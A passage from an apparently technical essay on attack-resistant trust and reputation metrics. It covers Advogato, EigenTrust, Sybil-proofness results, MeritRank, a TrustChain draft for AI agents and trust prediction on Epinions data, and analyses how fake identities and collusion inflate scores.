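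But M could get T accepted by giving up most of the fakes. If M endorsed only F1, and F1 endorsed T, both would get in. The metric limits how many bad agents are accepted but cannot keep out a particular one. Adding endorsements can also push an agent out, as endorsements of the other nineteen fakes do to T here. Levien accepted this as a drawback of a group metric. The added endorsements can hurt honest agents too, since those further out along C's branch would have to compete with the fakes for C's units.

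### Levien's bound

Levien's proof sorts accounts into three kinds. The attacker controls the bad ones. Confused accounts belong to honest people who have certified at least one bad account, and good accounts have certified none. The number of bad accounts that the metric accepts is then at most

∑ (cₓ − 1)

where the sum runs over all confused accounts x, and cₓ is the capacity of x. Every accepted account keeps one unit, so the total flow equals the number of accepted accounts. The units that bad accounts keep must all have come through confused accounts, since no good account links to a bad one. A confused account keeps one unit itself and so can pass on at most cₓ − 1.

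In the example, only C is confused, and the bound is 4. M and its two fakes account for 3 of those 4, because M cannot take in more than that. M could reach 4 by persuading C to endorse a second agent that M controls.

The bound depends heavily on which members are deceived, but not on how many bad accounts exist. With Advogato's capacities, one deceived member within two steps of the seed could let in 199 bad accounts, one three steps away could let in 49, and one seven steps away could let in none. The proof also assumes that the seed has no direct link to a bad account.

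### Ruderman's counterexample

Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, found a gap in this argument. The bound uses the capacities after the attack, but capacity depends on distance from the seed, and an attacker can shorten distances.

Ruderman takes capacities that fall with distance from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1, and supposes that the effort needed to deceive an account equals its capacity. The attacker deceives one account of capacity 400 and 400 remote accounts of capacity 1, for a total effort of 800. At those capacities, the bound allows 399 bad accounts. But the large account then certifies one of the attacker's accounts, which certifies all the remote ones. This puts the remote accounts two steps from the large account and raises the capacity of each to 25, so the bound rises to 400 × 24 + 399, or 9,999. In general, deceiving one account of capacity n and n remote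 accounts of capacity 1 takes an effort of 2n and raises the bound to about n²/16, so the attacker's possible gain grows with the square of the effort.

Matt Brubeck replied in the comments on Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* that whether the counterexample works depends on what the attacker can make deceived people do. It works if they can be led to certify any account the attacker chooses. Brubeck argued that Levien's proof holds if they certify only bad accounts, and that this narrower assumption is reasonable because an attacker controls how the bad accounts behave but not how other people's accounts appear. Ruderman answered that the large account doesn't have to certify the remote ones directly. It can certify a bad account that certifies them, and the attack then takes at most four times as much effort. Brubeck conceded the point.

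However, 9,999 is only an upper limit. The large account can pass on no more than 399 units, and the rest would have to reach the remote accounts through their honest endorsers, who had capacities of 2 at most before the attack. An attacker can still exceed the original bound if enough of those endorsers have spare capacity, but would probably stay far below Ruderman's number in a network of a few thousand people.

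Ruderman also saw little reason to believe that people one step closer to the seed are several times harder to trick. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, did better in the comparison. When PageRank starts from trusted pages, an attacker's gain is limited by the scores that the deceived pages had before the attack.

Even a sound limit on the number of bad accounts does not restrict what each one does once accepted, so a single spammer could send any number of messages. Levien's draft thesis therefore proposes treating the messages themselves as the flow. Each user sets how many messages to accept from each contact in a given period. To deliver a message, a server looks for a path with spare capacity from sender to recipient and uses up one unit of capacity on every link. The capacities refill over time. All spammers together can then send no more messages than the links from honest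 users to them allow. Levien had not built this system, but SumUp later used flow to limit false votes, and AgentValve now applies it to payments.

### Advogato in use

Advogato opened in November 1999. Members accepted by the metric could post articles and comments and edit information about projects. After about 18 months the graph had more than 1,000 active accounts, and Levien reported very little spam or trolling, which he called "strong anecdotal evidence" that the metric worked. The evidence is not much more than anecdotal, because Advogato was a small site for specialists, there was no similar site without the metric to compare it with, and spammers may have had little reason to target it.

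Advogato showed that people will build an endorsement graph by hand if they get something for it. On the wiki page *Advogato Trust Metric*, by Levien and Leighton, Levien wrote that qualified newcomers were routinely certified within an hour of joining. The metric was also quick to compute. *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO* (Levien, 2002) reports that it took about 180 milliseconds on a graph of a few thousand accounts, far less than reading the members' files from disk. Network Repository's copy of the graph, *advogato*, has about 5,200 accounts and 47,100 links.

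The certificates themselves caused more trouble. Somebody opened an account called "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. By December 2004, Ruderman reports, 288 members had certified this account as a Master, the fourth-highest number on the site, and the metric accepted it at that level. At least one of them was fairly sure that it was not Stallman but thought Stallman deserved the credit anyway. Flow methods depend on independent endorsers, and these 288 people were independent only in the graph, since most had presumably made the same mistake of believing a famous name.

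Members also disagreed with the labels. In a diary entry, apenwarr (2003) described certifying several colleagues who had just joined. apenwarr felt silly rating one of them, "a genius with real-life experience", as an Apprentice because most of his work was not free software, but followed the rules anyway, "because luckily it doesn't matter". Ruderman noticed that members felt pressure to certify their friends as Masters because certificates were public. Members also had a reason to certify people whose writing they enjoyed, because a separate filter for diaries used each reader as the trust root.

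A Master certificate also combined direct trust with referral trust, because it both rated someone's skill as a developer and let that person pass on trust at the highest level. Luke Leighton objected on the wiki page that one trusted Master's certificate was enough to create another Master, and proposed requiring more than one. That would have made a single careless Master less dangerous, but newcomers would have needed to know more people. It also would not have stopped the fake Stallman, who had hundreds of certificates.

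apenwarr had a different wish, to choose personal trust roots and apply the calculation to other things. Advogato's main metric gave every visitor the same answer, computed from four accounts that Levien had written into the program. Levien's draft thesis admits that this was a concern, but found little demand for alternatives.

In *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2009) judged that the site's two metrics had met their goals, but stressed that the assumptions behind such a calculation have to match how the real site works. Massa, Salvetti and Tomasoni (2009) analyzed four years of Advogato's trust network in *Bowling Alone and Trust Decline in Social Network Sites*. Willison (2006) had noted with regret in September 2006 that the site was going offline, but Steve Rainwater took over its maintenance in 2007 and kept it running until 2016.

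## EigenTrust and the limits of a single score for everyone

Advogato's metric sorted members into three levels, but the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s needed a finer measure. Their users downloaded files from strangers' computers, called peers, and some peers answered almost any request with a decoy that did not work. Since such a peer could produce unlimited decoys, it made more sense to identify bad peers than bad files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to turn peers' ratings of one another into a global reputation for each peer.

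In EigenTrust, a good rating after a download acts as an endorsement. The method assumes that peers who supply good files also rate others honestly, so it uses one number for both direct and referral trust.

### How EigenTrust computes a score

Each peer i counts its satisfactory downloads from peer j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. The result is sᵢⱼ. EigenTrust sets negative results to zero and divides by the total:

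cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Each peer thus has one unit of trust to hand out. Without this step, a malicious peer could rate its friends as highly as it liked. The step also loses information, because a peer that has cheated i looks the same as one i has never met.

Peer i can then ask the peers it has dealt with for their opinions and weight each opinion by its own trust in the peer that gives it. It can then ask their contacts, and so on. In a well-connected network, every peer that does this gets the same answer after enough rounds, so the score is global. The calculation is PageRank with ratings in place of web links. If a surfer moves between peers at random, going from peer i to peer j with probability cᵢⱼ, a peer's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

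A group of peers that rate only one another would trap this surfer. EigenTrust therefore sends the surfer back, with probability a at each step, to one of a few pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers. These are its trust roots. Each round of the calculation becomes

new tⱼ = (1 − a) × Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a × pⱼ

where tⱼ is the score of peer j, and pⱼ is j's share of one unit divided among the pre-trusted peers (zero for everyone else).

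Four peers are enough to show the effect. A and B are honest, and one attacker controls M and N. A has given good ratings only to B. B has received four good files and one bad one from A, one good file from M, and two bad ones from N. B's net ratings are 3 for A, 1 for M and −2 for N, so it gives A 0.75 of its trust, M 0.25 and N none. M and N rate only each other.

Suppose first that there are no pre-trusted peers and everyone starts with 0.25. After one round, A has 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, B has 0.25, M has 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.31, and N has 0.25. In every round, some of B's trust goes to M, and none returns to A or B. After twenty rounds, M and N hold 97% of all the trust.

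Now let A be pre-trusted and set a to 0.2. The scores settle where all four of these equations hold:

- t_A = 0.6 t_B + 0.2
- t_B = 0.8 t_A
- t_M = 0.2 t_B + 0.8 t_N
- t_N = 0.8 t_M

The last column of the table shows the scores if M and N rate nobody. EigenTrust then passes their trust to the pre-trusted peers.

| Peer | No pre-trusted peer, after 20 rounds | A pre-trusted, M and N collude | A pre-trusted, M and N rate nobody |
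|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| M | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| N | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0 |

Pre-trusting A keeps both honest peers ahead of the attacker. But collusion still doubles M's score, and it gives N a score nearly half of B's, even though N has only ever sent B bad files.

### Simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks with about 60 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and varying numbers of malicious ones. The malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected peers on arrival, so that they would see as many requests as possible. Good peers also sent out a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. A downloader chose among the peers that offered a file with probability proportional to their scores, except that 10% of downloads went to peers with a score of zero, to give newcomers a chance. (When downloaders always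 chose the highest score, one peer ended up with almost all the traffic.)

In one test, the malicious peers sent only bad files and formed a ring in which each gave all its trust to the next. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Malicious peers did more damage when they also sent some good files. With 20 of them among 53 good peers, the damage was greatest when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad.

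The attacker needed even fewer good uploads when it divided the work among its peers. Some malicious peers sent only good files and gave all their trust to others that sent only bad ones. The first group never lost their reputation, because they never cheated anyone themselves. The attacker could then cause 5,000 bad downloads with about 400 good uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious peer mixed good files with bad.

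Kamvar and colleagues conceded that a Sybil attack would work, though they did not simulate one. An attacker could flood the pool of unknown peers with new identities, using each for one bad upload before discarding it, and honest newcomers would rarely be chosen. They suggested making each new identity solve a puzzle that computers cannot solve, but this does not help in a network of AI agents, where the honest members are programs too. EigenTrust also offers no protection against a peer that sends one virus for every 99 good files.

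### Loops of fake identities

Traupman (2007) called EigenTrust's claims to resist collusion and Sybils (fake accounts) false in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*. In Traupman's simulated market, an attacker created fake accounts and exchanged good ratings with each of them. A random surfer following these ratings who reached the attacker kept returning to it from the fakes. One fake account raised the attacker's score measurably, and fifty fakes more than doubled it. Groups of real users who agreed to give one another top ratings also gained.

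These results are compatible with the earlier simulations, because Kamvar and colleagues counted bad downloads while Traupman measured attackers' scores. The malicious peers in the ring never sent a good file, so honest peers gave them no trust for the ring to multiply. In the example above, a single good rating from B gave M enough trust to multiply.

Traupman also objected that pre-trusted peers are a tempting target for corruption, since fakes created by one of them had scores nine times as high as other fakes. Another objection was that a trader's score grows with the number of deals, so a busy trader who often cheats can outscore a careful newcomer. Traupman proposed comparing each trader with the highest-scoring trader who has received the same number of ratings. Deals with fakes then no longer help the attacker, because every extra rating raises the standard the attacker has to meet.

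### Copying the whole graph

EigenTrust's weakness extends beyond its own formula to symmetric rules, which use only the shape of the graph and ignore who the agents are. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

To prove this, suppose a symmetric rule gives M a lower score than B. M can create a fake copy of every agent in the graph and reproduce every endorsement among the copies. The graph now consists of two identical halves, so the rule must give B and its copy the same score. M controls that copy, so it now has an identity that scores as high as B. Any agent that ranks below another can do the same. The attack requires no endorsements from honest agents, but the attacker must be able to see the graph and create as many new identities as the graph has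 members.

PageRank in its simplest form, where the surfer may restart at any page with equal probability, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable to this attack. A rule can avoid the problem by starting from a particular agent. If A computes trust outward from itself, the copied half of the graph receives none, because the computation starts at A rather than at its copy, and no chain of endorsements leads from A to that half.

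Traupman took the theorem to cover EigenTrust too, on the grounds that its pre-trusted peers are the same for every query. That seems to go too far. An attacker can copy a pre-trusted peer's ratings but not its place on the list, so the copied half scores zero, as it would with Advogato's four seed accounts. EigenTrust fails because of loops, and a personal version that starts from A has the same weakness. A fixed starting point is thus necessary to resist Sybils but does not suffice. (Whether personal scores predict behaviour better than global ones is a separate question, which researchers tested on ratings from the shopping site Epinions.)

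### Raising a score and raising a rank

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which rules based on paths or flows from a starting agent are Sybil-proof. They called a rule value-Sybil-proof if none of an attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker did before the attack. A rule is rank-Sybil-proof if none of those identities can match or overtake an agent that scored higher than the attacker before the attack.

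An attacker can rise in rank without raising its own score, by lowering the scores of others. Suppose an agent's score is the maximum flow it can receive from A. A endorses V with a capacity of 2 and W with a capacity of 1, and V endorses W with a capacity of 2, so V scores 2 and W scores 3. V cannot raise its own score, even with fake identities. But if V withdraws its endorsement of W, W's score falls to 1 and V overtakes it. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call maximum flow Sybil-proof for both score and rank. This is true of the attacks they consider, which only add identities and edges.

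Scoring each agent by its strongest chain from A, with link strengths of at most 1, also prevents V from lowering a higher-scoring agent's score by withdrawing endorsements. A chain never gets stronger as it gets longer, so the higher-scoring agent's strongest chain cannot pass through V.

But neither property limits how many fakes get in. In the example graph, with every link at full strength, the strongest-chain rule gives all twenty fakes and T the same score as M. This doesn't help M rank higher in a list, but M gains a great deal if each fake can use its score to obtain something, such as a free service.

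### Spending trust

Resnick and Sami's *Sybilproof Transitive Trust Protocols* (2009) treats trust as a balance that an agent can use up. Each agent keeps an account for every other agent and deals directly with those whose balance would cover the loss from a bad deal. If the balance is too low, the two may still be able to deal through a chain of intermediaries whose accounts cover the risk. This allows more deals, but one attacker may control several links of the chain.

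Resnick and Sami proved that "some friction is unavoidable": any protocol that prevents an attacker from making a net profit across all its identities will sometimes reduce the expected sum of the trust balances, even when a deal is profitable on average. Agents that rely heavily on indirect trust can therefore use up the balances that allow them to trade, and may have to limit how often they do so.

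*On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) studies networks whose members work for one another without payment, for example by passing on files or data. An accounting mechanism adds up reports of who has worked for whom, and each agent uses the resulting scores to decide whom to serve next. Fake agents are more dangerous here than fake pages are in web search, because a fake agent with a high score can request work until its score is used up and then be replaced by another fake. A fake page with a high score is of little use to the owner of another page.

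They proved that an accounting mechanism cannot be Sybil-proof if it meets four conditions:

- Agents with no recorded work do not affect the scores of others.
- From the point of view of the agent that computes the scores, the names of the others make no difference.
- A single good report can be enough to raise a stranger's score above the default.
- No agent can benefit by misreporting the work it has done or received.

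The proof compares a real worker with an invented one. Suppose J has worked for A, and A now listens to J's reports. K, a stranger to A, does some work for J, and J reports this truthfully. By the third condition, K's score rises, and the proof assumes it rises enough for A to work for K. Now suppose J invents an agent S and reports that S did the same work. The two cases look the same to A except for the name, so A works for S too, and J has obtained real work with a false report.

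Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this proof, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The attack was supposed to require no work, but J had to work for A before A would take J's reports into account, and the benefit from one fake might not exceed that work. Stannat and colleagues closed the gap by adding the condition that a fake's score does not fall when J reports on more fakes. J can then work for A once and benefit from any number of fakes. Several existing mechanisms meet this condition.

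*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, a later paper by the same two authors (Seuken and Parkes, 2014), also seems to avoid the gap. It defines strong transitive trust to mean that an agent that trusts J also serves everyone J refers to it, however many there are. Any mechanism with this property lets an attacker gain without limit from a fixed amount of work. A weaker form of transitive trust can prevent unlimited gains, but not smaller ones.

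One way to weaken transitive trust is to require more witnesses. The 2011 paper describes a procedure that removes every possible group of up to K agents in turn, recomputes a stranger's score each time and keeps the lowest result. This limits how much an attacker with K or fewer fakes can gain. In the example graph, K = 1 reduces T's score to zero, but it also reduces D's to zero, as a rule requiring two endorsers would. If agents meet at random, the chance that a stranger has K witnesses falls exponentially as K rises, so a higher K quickly makes most honest strangers unreachable.

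### Tolerating a bounded gain

Since no useful rule of this kind can rule out every gain, some researchers have tried to keep the gain in proportion to what the attacker contributes. *Sybil-resistant trust mechanisms in distributed systems* (Otte, 2016) used maximum flow to limit the gain from fake identities. Stannat and colleagues set out general conditions for such limits. Two of these conditions are that fakes side by side must share what a single fake would get, and that the scores along a chain of fakes must add up to a finite total, however long the chain. An attacker can then take an unlimited amount only by contributing an unlimited amount. Stannat and colleagues consider this enough to keep a network alive, though a finite limit can still allow a large gain.

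MeritRank, an algorithm from Delft University of Technology, follows this approach. Its designers argue that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: working for any kind of contribution, needing no trusted parties, and fully resisting Sybils. They give up full resistance and aim only to tolerate Sybils. MeritRank scores agents by how often random walks from a chosen starting point reach them, and it limits attackers through decay. Transitivity decay gives each walk a chance of ending at every step, so long chains of fake agents earn little. Connectivity decay lowers the scores of agents that the walks reach almost entirely through one other agent.

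In the example graph, suppose walks start at A and continue with probability 0.85 at each step. A walk reaches D and M with probability 0.36 each, and T with probability 0.26, whether M has twenty fakes or a thousand. M can get more visits by rearranging its side of the graph, for instance by adding loops. But a walk that crosses from C to M makes an average of at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, visits on that side, so all of M's identities together average at most 0.36 × 6.7 = 2.4 visits per walk. Connectivity decay would reduce T's score further, and D's too, because walks reach D only through B.

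Limiting scores does not necessarily limit what an attacker can take. Stannat and colleagues note that personalized PageRank scores cannot exceed 1, but an attacker with a single fake identity can still obtain unlimited work for a fixed contribution. How much an attacker can take depends largely on how agents use the scores and whether accepting a service lowers an agent's score.

### The TrustChain draft for AI agents

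TrustChain is a protocol for recording deals between strangers without a central authority. *Trustchain protocol* (Pouwelse, 2018) presented it as an alternative to platforms such as eBay and Uber. Each party keeps its own chain of signed records, and both parties sign each deal. That specification left open how to compute trust from the records. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) gives a method for computing it and adapts the protocol to AI agents. An agent can also record actions that involve no other party, such as using a tool, but these records earn it no trust by themselves because they cannot connect it to anyone.

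The score is a product of three factors:

trust = connectivity × integrity × diversity

Connectivity, computed by maximum flow or MeritRank, measures how well an agent's deals link it to a set of seed agents. The first version of the draft, from March 2026, listed only maximum flow. The draft's form of MeritRank has transitivity decay but no connectivity decay. Integrity is the share of the agent's chain that precedes the first error. Diversity is the number of different partners divided by five, capped at 1. Under a rule named the Sybil gate, an agent with no link to the seeds scores zero, whatever its other factors.

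The gate stops fakes that have no link to honest agents, as in the draft's example attack, but the example graph has one such link. If A is the only seed and each endorsement counts as one completed deal, B, C, D, M and T all have a maximum-flow connectivity of 0.17, and integrity is 1 throughout. Diversity separates them, but in the wrong order. D has one partner and scores 0.03. B and C have two each and score 0.07. M and T have at least twenty each, nearly all of them fake, and score 0.17. T therefore scores five times as high as D and higher than any honest agent except the seed.

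The diversity factor causes this because it counts partners whether or not anyone trusts them, and MeritRank would not correct it. The graph also counts every recorded deal equally, regardless of the quality of the work.

For connectivity, the draft defines the flow score as a share between 0 and 1 and then divides it by 3, so agents other than the seeds and those acting on delegated authority can never score above one third. If "share" is a mistake and the draft means the flow itself, which would also fit its worked example, a large volume of deals along a single path would earn the maximum score, even though the threshold of 3 is supposed to represent independent paths.

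Review could correct these faults, and the draft is still at an early stage. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Iftode submitted it as an individual, with "Experimental" as its intended status, and it has no formal standing as a standard. Two implementations exist, one in Rust and one in Python. The current version is dated 9 June 2026 and expires on 11 December 2026.

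## Epinions: testing local trust against global reputation

Cheng and Friedman's theorem gives agent A a reason to compute trust from its own position in the graph, but it does not show that a local score predicts whom A will find reliable any better than a global score does. Testing this requires a large graph of real endorsements, and researchers have used the one from the shopping site Epinions for more than twenty years.

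Epinions users reviewed anything from toasters to colleges. They could also declare trust or distrust in one another, and the site used these statements to choose which reviews each reader saw. Guha's *Open Rating Systems* presents the site as a case study in finding good content where anyone can rate. Reviewers earned royalties based on how often people read their reviews, which led many to game the system. Partly for this reason, Epinions introduced distrust about six months after launch.

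### The data and the test

Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, obtained an Epinions graph of 131,829 users and 841,372 statements, 85% of which expressed trust. Epinions is still in use as the main benchmark in *Signed-Graph Recommendation as Structural Consistency Maximization* (2026), which describes it as the only known public dataset with trust, distrust and item ratings.

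Guha and colleagues hid one statement, such as user i's trust in user j, and predicted it from all the others. They repeated this for 3,250 statements. Since a program that always predicted "trust" would be wrong only 15% of the time, they also reported errors on a subset of 498 trust and 498 distrust statements, where that program would be wrong half the time.

### Four ways to pass trust along

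They combined four rules of inference, shown here with an extra agent E.

| Rule | Known | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation | A trusts B, and B trusts D | A trusts D |
| Co-citation | A trusts B, and E trusts both B and D | A trusts D |
| Transpose trust | A trusts B | B trusts A |
| Trust coupling | A trusts B, and B and E trust the same people | A trusts E |

Let W be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if i trusts j, and let Wᵀ be the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, which follows statements backwards. One step of propagation is then

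C = α₁W + α₂WᵀW + α₃Wᵀ + α₄WWᵀ

where the α's are the weights of the four rules, in the order of the table. Multiplying by C repeatedly extends the inference to longer chains.

The program can ignore distrust. It can also let trust spread through many steps and apply distrust only at the last one ("one-step distrust"), so that A takes B's warning about M seriously but disregards whatever M says. Or it can treat distrust as negative trust and let both spread together ("propagated distrust").

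The result is a number, which the program has to turn into a yes or no. The most successful method, majority rounding, ranks everyone i has already rated by computed score, inserts j into the ranking, and gives j the majority label among its nearest neighbours.

Guha and colleagues tried 81 combinations. The best was wrong on 6.4% of all the hidden statements and 14.7% of the balanced subset. It used all four rules with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, one-step distrust and majority rounding, and took the result after the last round of propagation without adding in earlier rounds. With the same rounding and the same kind of propagation, the errors on the balanced subset were:

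| Rules used | Distrust ignored | One-step distrust | Propagated distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct propagation only | 17.5% | 16.2% | 20.6% |
| Co-citation only | 19.0% | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| All four | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The good result for co-citation surprised the researchers, because co-citation does not use chains of endorsements. But the gap between 15.9% and 14.7% is about twelve statements out of 996, and choosing the best of 81 combinations on the same test cases makes that combination look better than it is.

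Rounding made a much larger difference. Using one cut-off based on the overall share of trust raised the best combination's error rate on the balanced subset from 14.7% to 25.3%. Much of the accuracy therefore came from comparing j with people i had already judged. A newcomer cannot make that comparison. Agent A has endorsed two agents and distrusted nobody, so majority rounding would predict that A trusts everyone.

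Long chains may not have added much either. In *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks*, Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010) predicted each hidden statement using only how much trust and distrust i gave and j received, and whether trust or distrust linked them to each common contact. Their error on balanced Epinions data was 6.6%, less than half the earlier figure. However, their main results cover only pairs with at least 25 common contacts, which provide more evidence for a prediction.

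### Why the enemy of an enemy need not be a friend

Suppose A distrusts M, and M distrusts T. Guha and colleagues point out that A's distrust can mean two things. If A thinks M's values are the opposite of its own, M's distrust of T is a reason for A to trust T. If A thinks M has poor judgement, and M thinks the same of T, then A should distrust T strongly.

Propagated distrust treats a user as trusted if someone you distrust distrusts them, because two negatives multiply to a positive. Repeated propagation around a loop with an odd number of distrust statements also gives the absurd result that a user distrusts themselves. With direct propagation and the single cut-off, this treatment of distrust was wrong on 36.5% of all hidden statements, far worse than always answering "trust".

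Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg counted 13.4 million triangles of users on Epinions in a companion paper, *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010). Their counts ignore the direction of the statements and imply the following shares for three linked users X, Y and Z:

| Link between X and Y | Link between Y and Z | Share of X–Z links that are trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Trust | 98% |
| One trust, the other distrust | | 42% |
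| Distrust | Distrust | 78% |

When a user was linked to an enemy's enemy, the link was thus usually one of trust, but less often than the 85% for all links. The direction of the links also matters. On Epinions, Slashdot and Wikipedia, Leskovec and colleagues found that when X distrusted Y and Y distrusted Z, this was evidence of distrust between X and Z.

Hao and Kovács (2023), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, object to how such studies define chance. Some users are involved in far more distrust than others, and a fair comparison has to hold these differences fixed. With them fixed, the enemy of an enemy is a friend more often than chance would predict. Hao, Platnick and Kovács (2024), in *Social balance in directed networks*, found a similar pattern when they took direction into account. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because two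 users who are both involved in a lot of distrust may be less likely than average to trust each other, yet more likely than their involvement in distrust alone would suggest.

For agent A, the security argument seems to me decisive whichever statistics are right.

If A treated a distrusted agent's distrust as a reason to trust, an attacker could run one agent that A distrusts and have it declare distrust of T. A would then trust T, although the attacker had deceived nobody. One-step distrust prevents this because A ignores the opinions of agents it distrusts.

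Many later metrics leave out distrust. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) notes that successors of PageRank and EigenTrust mainly pass trust forward, and proposes sending negative feedback back along the endorsements. In the example graph, a complaint about M would also count against C, who vouched for M.

### Controversial users and MoleTrust

*Trust metrics on controversial users* (Massa and Avesani, 2007) shows that a significant portion of Epinions users were trusted by many people and distrusted by many others. This contradicts the assumption behind a global score, that each user has one correct value.

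A global average handles such a user badly. Suppose ten people trust a reviewer and ten distrust them. If the test hides one statement of trust, nine remain against ten statements of distrust, so the majority predicts distrust. Hiding a statement of distrust reverses the majority, so the prediction is wrong in all twenty cases. A local metric can do better if the people who trust the reviewer also tend to trust one another.

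Massa and Avesani's local metric, MoleTrust, works outward from A:

1. It sorts agents by their distance from A and drops those beyond a chosen horizon, such as three steps.
2. It keeps only statements that lead from one distance to the next. This removes all loops, including the kind that inflates scores in EigenTrust.
3. It gives A a score of 1 and then scores the agents one step away, two steps away and so on. Each agent's score is the average of the statements about it, weighted by the scores of those who made them.

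In symbols, the score of agent j is

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢwᵢⱼ / Σᵢ tᵢ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 for trust and 0 for distrust. The sums run over agents i one step closer to A that have made a statement about j and whose own score reaches a threshold, such as 0.6.

In the example graph, every agent within the horizon scores 1, because MoleTrust does not discount for distance. With a horizon of three steps, all twenty fakes score 1 but T gets no score. With four steps, T also scores 1.

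If B distrusts M, however, M has one trust statement and one distrust statement from equally trusted agents and scores 0.5. That is below the threshold, so MoleTrust ignores M's endorsements, and neither the fakes nor T gets a score. But M can use the same rule against honest agents. If D endorses a new agent E, and M distrusts E while M still has its full score, E drops to 0.5 and A ignores E's endorsements.

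Massa and Avesani conclude that predicting trust in controversial users requires local metrics. The results of simple baselines in Leskovec and colleagues also support local prediction. Predicting that i shares the majority's opinion of j, which amounts to using a global reputation, did relatively poorly on all three sites. Predicting that i judges j as i usually judges others worked well on two of them. This second rule uses no information about j, so some of the apparent success of local prediction may come from knowing which users trust others readily.

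MoleTrust itself is not an especially accurate predictor. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLM4Trust* on 1,000 pairs of Epinions users, and it scored 0.691, where 1 means that every prediction is correct. The language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.881 when given three solved examples and a few statements from around each pair. If the sample had the usual share of trust, always answering "trust" would have scored about 0.85, well above MoleTrust and not far below the language model.

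### Predicting well and predicting at all

A local metric can score a stranger only if a chain of links leads to them. The structure of the Epinions graph therefore puts a rough ceiling on a metric's coverage, the share of cases in which it gives an answer. Guha and colleagues found a core of 41,441 users who could all reach one another. Another 39,888 could reach the core, and the core could reach a further 30,823. The connected part of the graph had 119,130 users, so chains through the core link about 41% of all ordered pairs of users in that part. This figure includes chains of any length and counts distrust as a link, so a metric that follows trust for three steps will reach fewer pairs.

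A global average can score any user who has received at least one statement. In the nearly identical version of the graph that Leskovec and colleagues used, it could score 80,668 of 119,217 users, or 68%. Everyone could use these scores, including newcomers who had not yet trusted anybody.

A longer horizon raises MoleTrust's coverage, but it also brings in opinions from people A knows less about. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a metric can improve it by giving no prediction in hard cases. Suppose a local metric gives predictions for 40 strangers out of 100 and 2 are wrong, while a global average gives predictions for 68 and 10 are wrong. The global average gives more correct predictions, 58 against 38, but each one is less reliable. If a bad translation of a contract would harm A far more than turning away a good translator, A should prefer the local metric, even though it will often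 give no prediction.

Local scores also carry a risk that neither figure measures. In *Trust It Forward*, Massa (2012) warns that a system that weights all opinions equally may become majority rule, while one that counts only the opinions of similar users may become an echo chamber. An agent in an echo chamber could miss a well-founded warning about T because everyone who had dealt with T was outside its circle.

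### What a correct prediction proves

The hidden-statement test measures whether a metric can predict what people said, not whether they were right. On Advogato, 288 members certified the fake Richard Stallman, and the test would have counted a prediction of any of those certificates as correct. Fake identities can even improve a metric's results. M's endorsements of its twenty fakes follow such a regular pattern that most methods would predict them easily.

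Three of the four rules in the best combination would also be dangerous in a network with attackers. Under co-citation, if M endorses both B and T, then A, which trusts B, will gain some trust in T. Under trust coupling, M can gain some of A's trust just by endorsing the same agents as B. Under transpose trust, M can gain some of B's trust by endorsing B. None of these attacks requires an honest agent to make a mistaken endorsement. An attack through direct propagation does, but Guha and colleagues gave that rule only 0.4 of the weight because the mixture predicted best on Epinions.

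The test cases were also easier than judging a stranger. Every hidden statement concerned two people who had already come across each other, and for most pairs the shortest remaining path had only two steps. Hao and colleagues report that about 30% of the links on Epinions belong to pairs who trust each other. Hiding one statement therefore often leaves the statement in the other direction visible. *TCHG* (2026) uses a stricter test, which splits the Epinions data by time and separates users the model has already observed from those it has not.

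These predictions also depend on people's tastes staying fairly stable. Two readers who liked the same reviewers last year will probably agree about another one this year, but an AI agent's owner can replace the model behind it overnight. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting the next statement, which assumes stable identities, from detecting fraud, which must handle parties that change their behaviour. Two agents that run the same model may also agree about everything, but their agreement is then hardly independent evidence.

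Deliberate tampering makes prediction harder still. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the statements around each pair in a network of Bitcoin traders, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 11 percentage points. When they also gave the flipped statements the most recent dates, the score fell by 22 points.

Disagreement also means something different in the two settings. Two Epinions readers could disagree about a film reviewer and both be right, since each wanted reviews that suited their own taste, whereas a mistranslated clause is wrong for every client. If some agents trust T and others do not, some may be lying, and A does well to listen to those it knows. The exception is when T treats those agents better than it would treat A, as Carol's garage did with Bob.

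## SybilLimit, SumUp and the search for fake accounts

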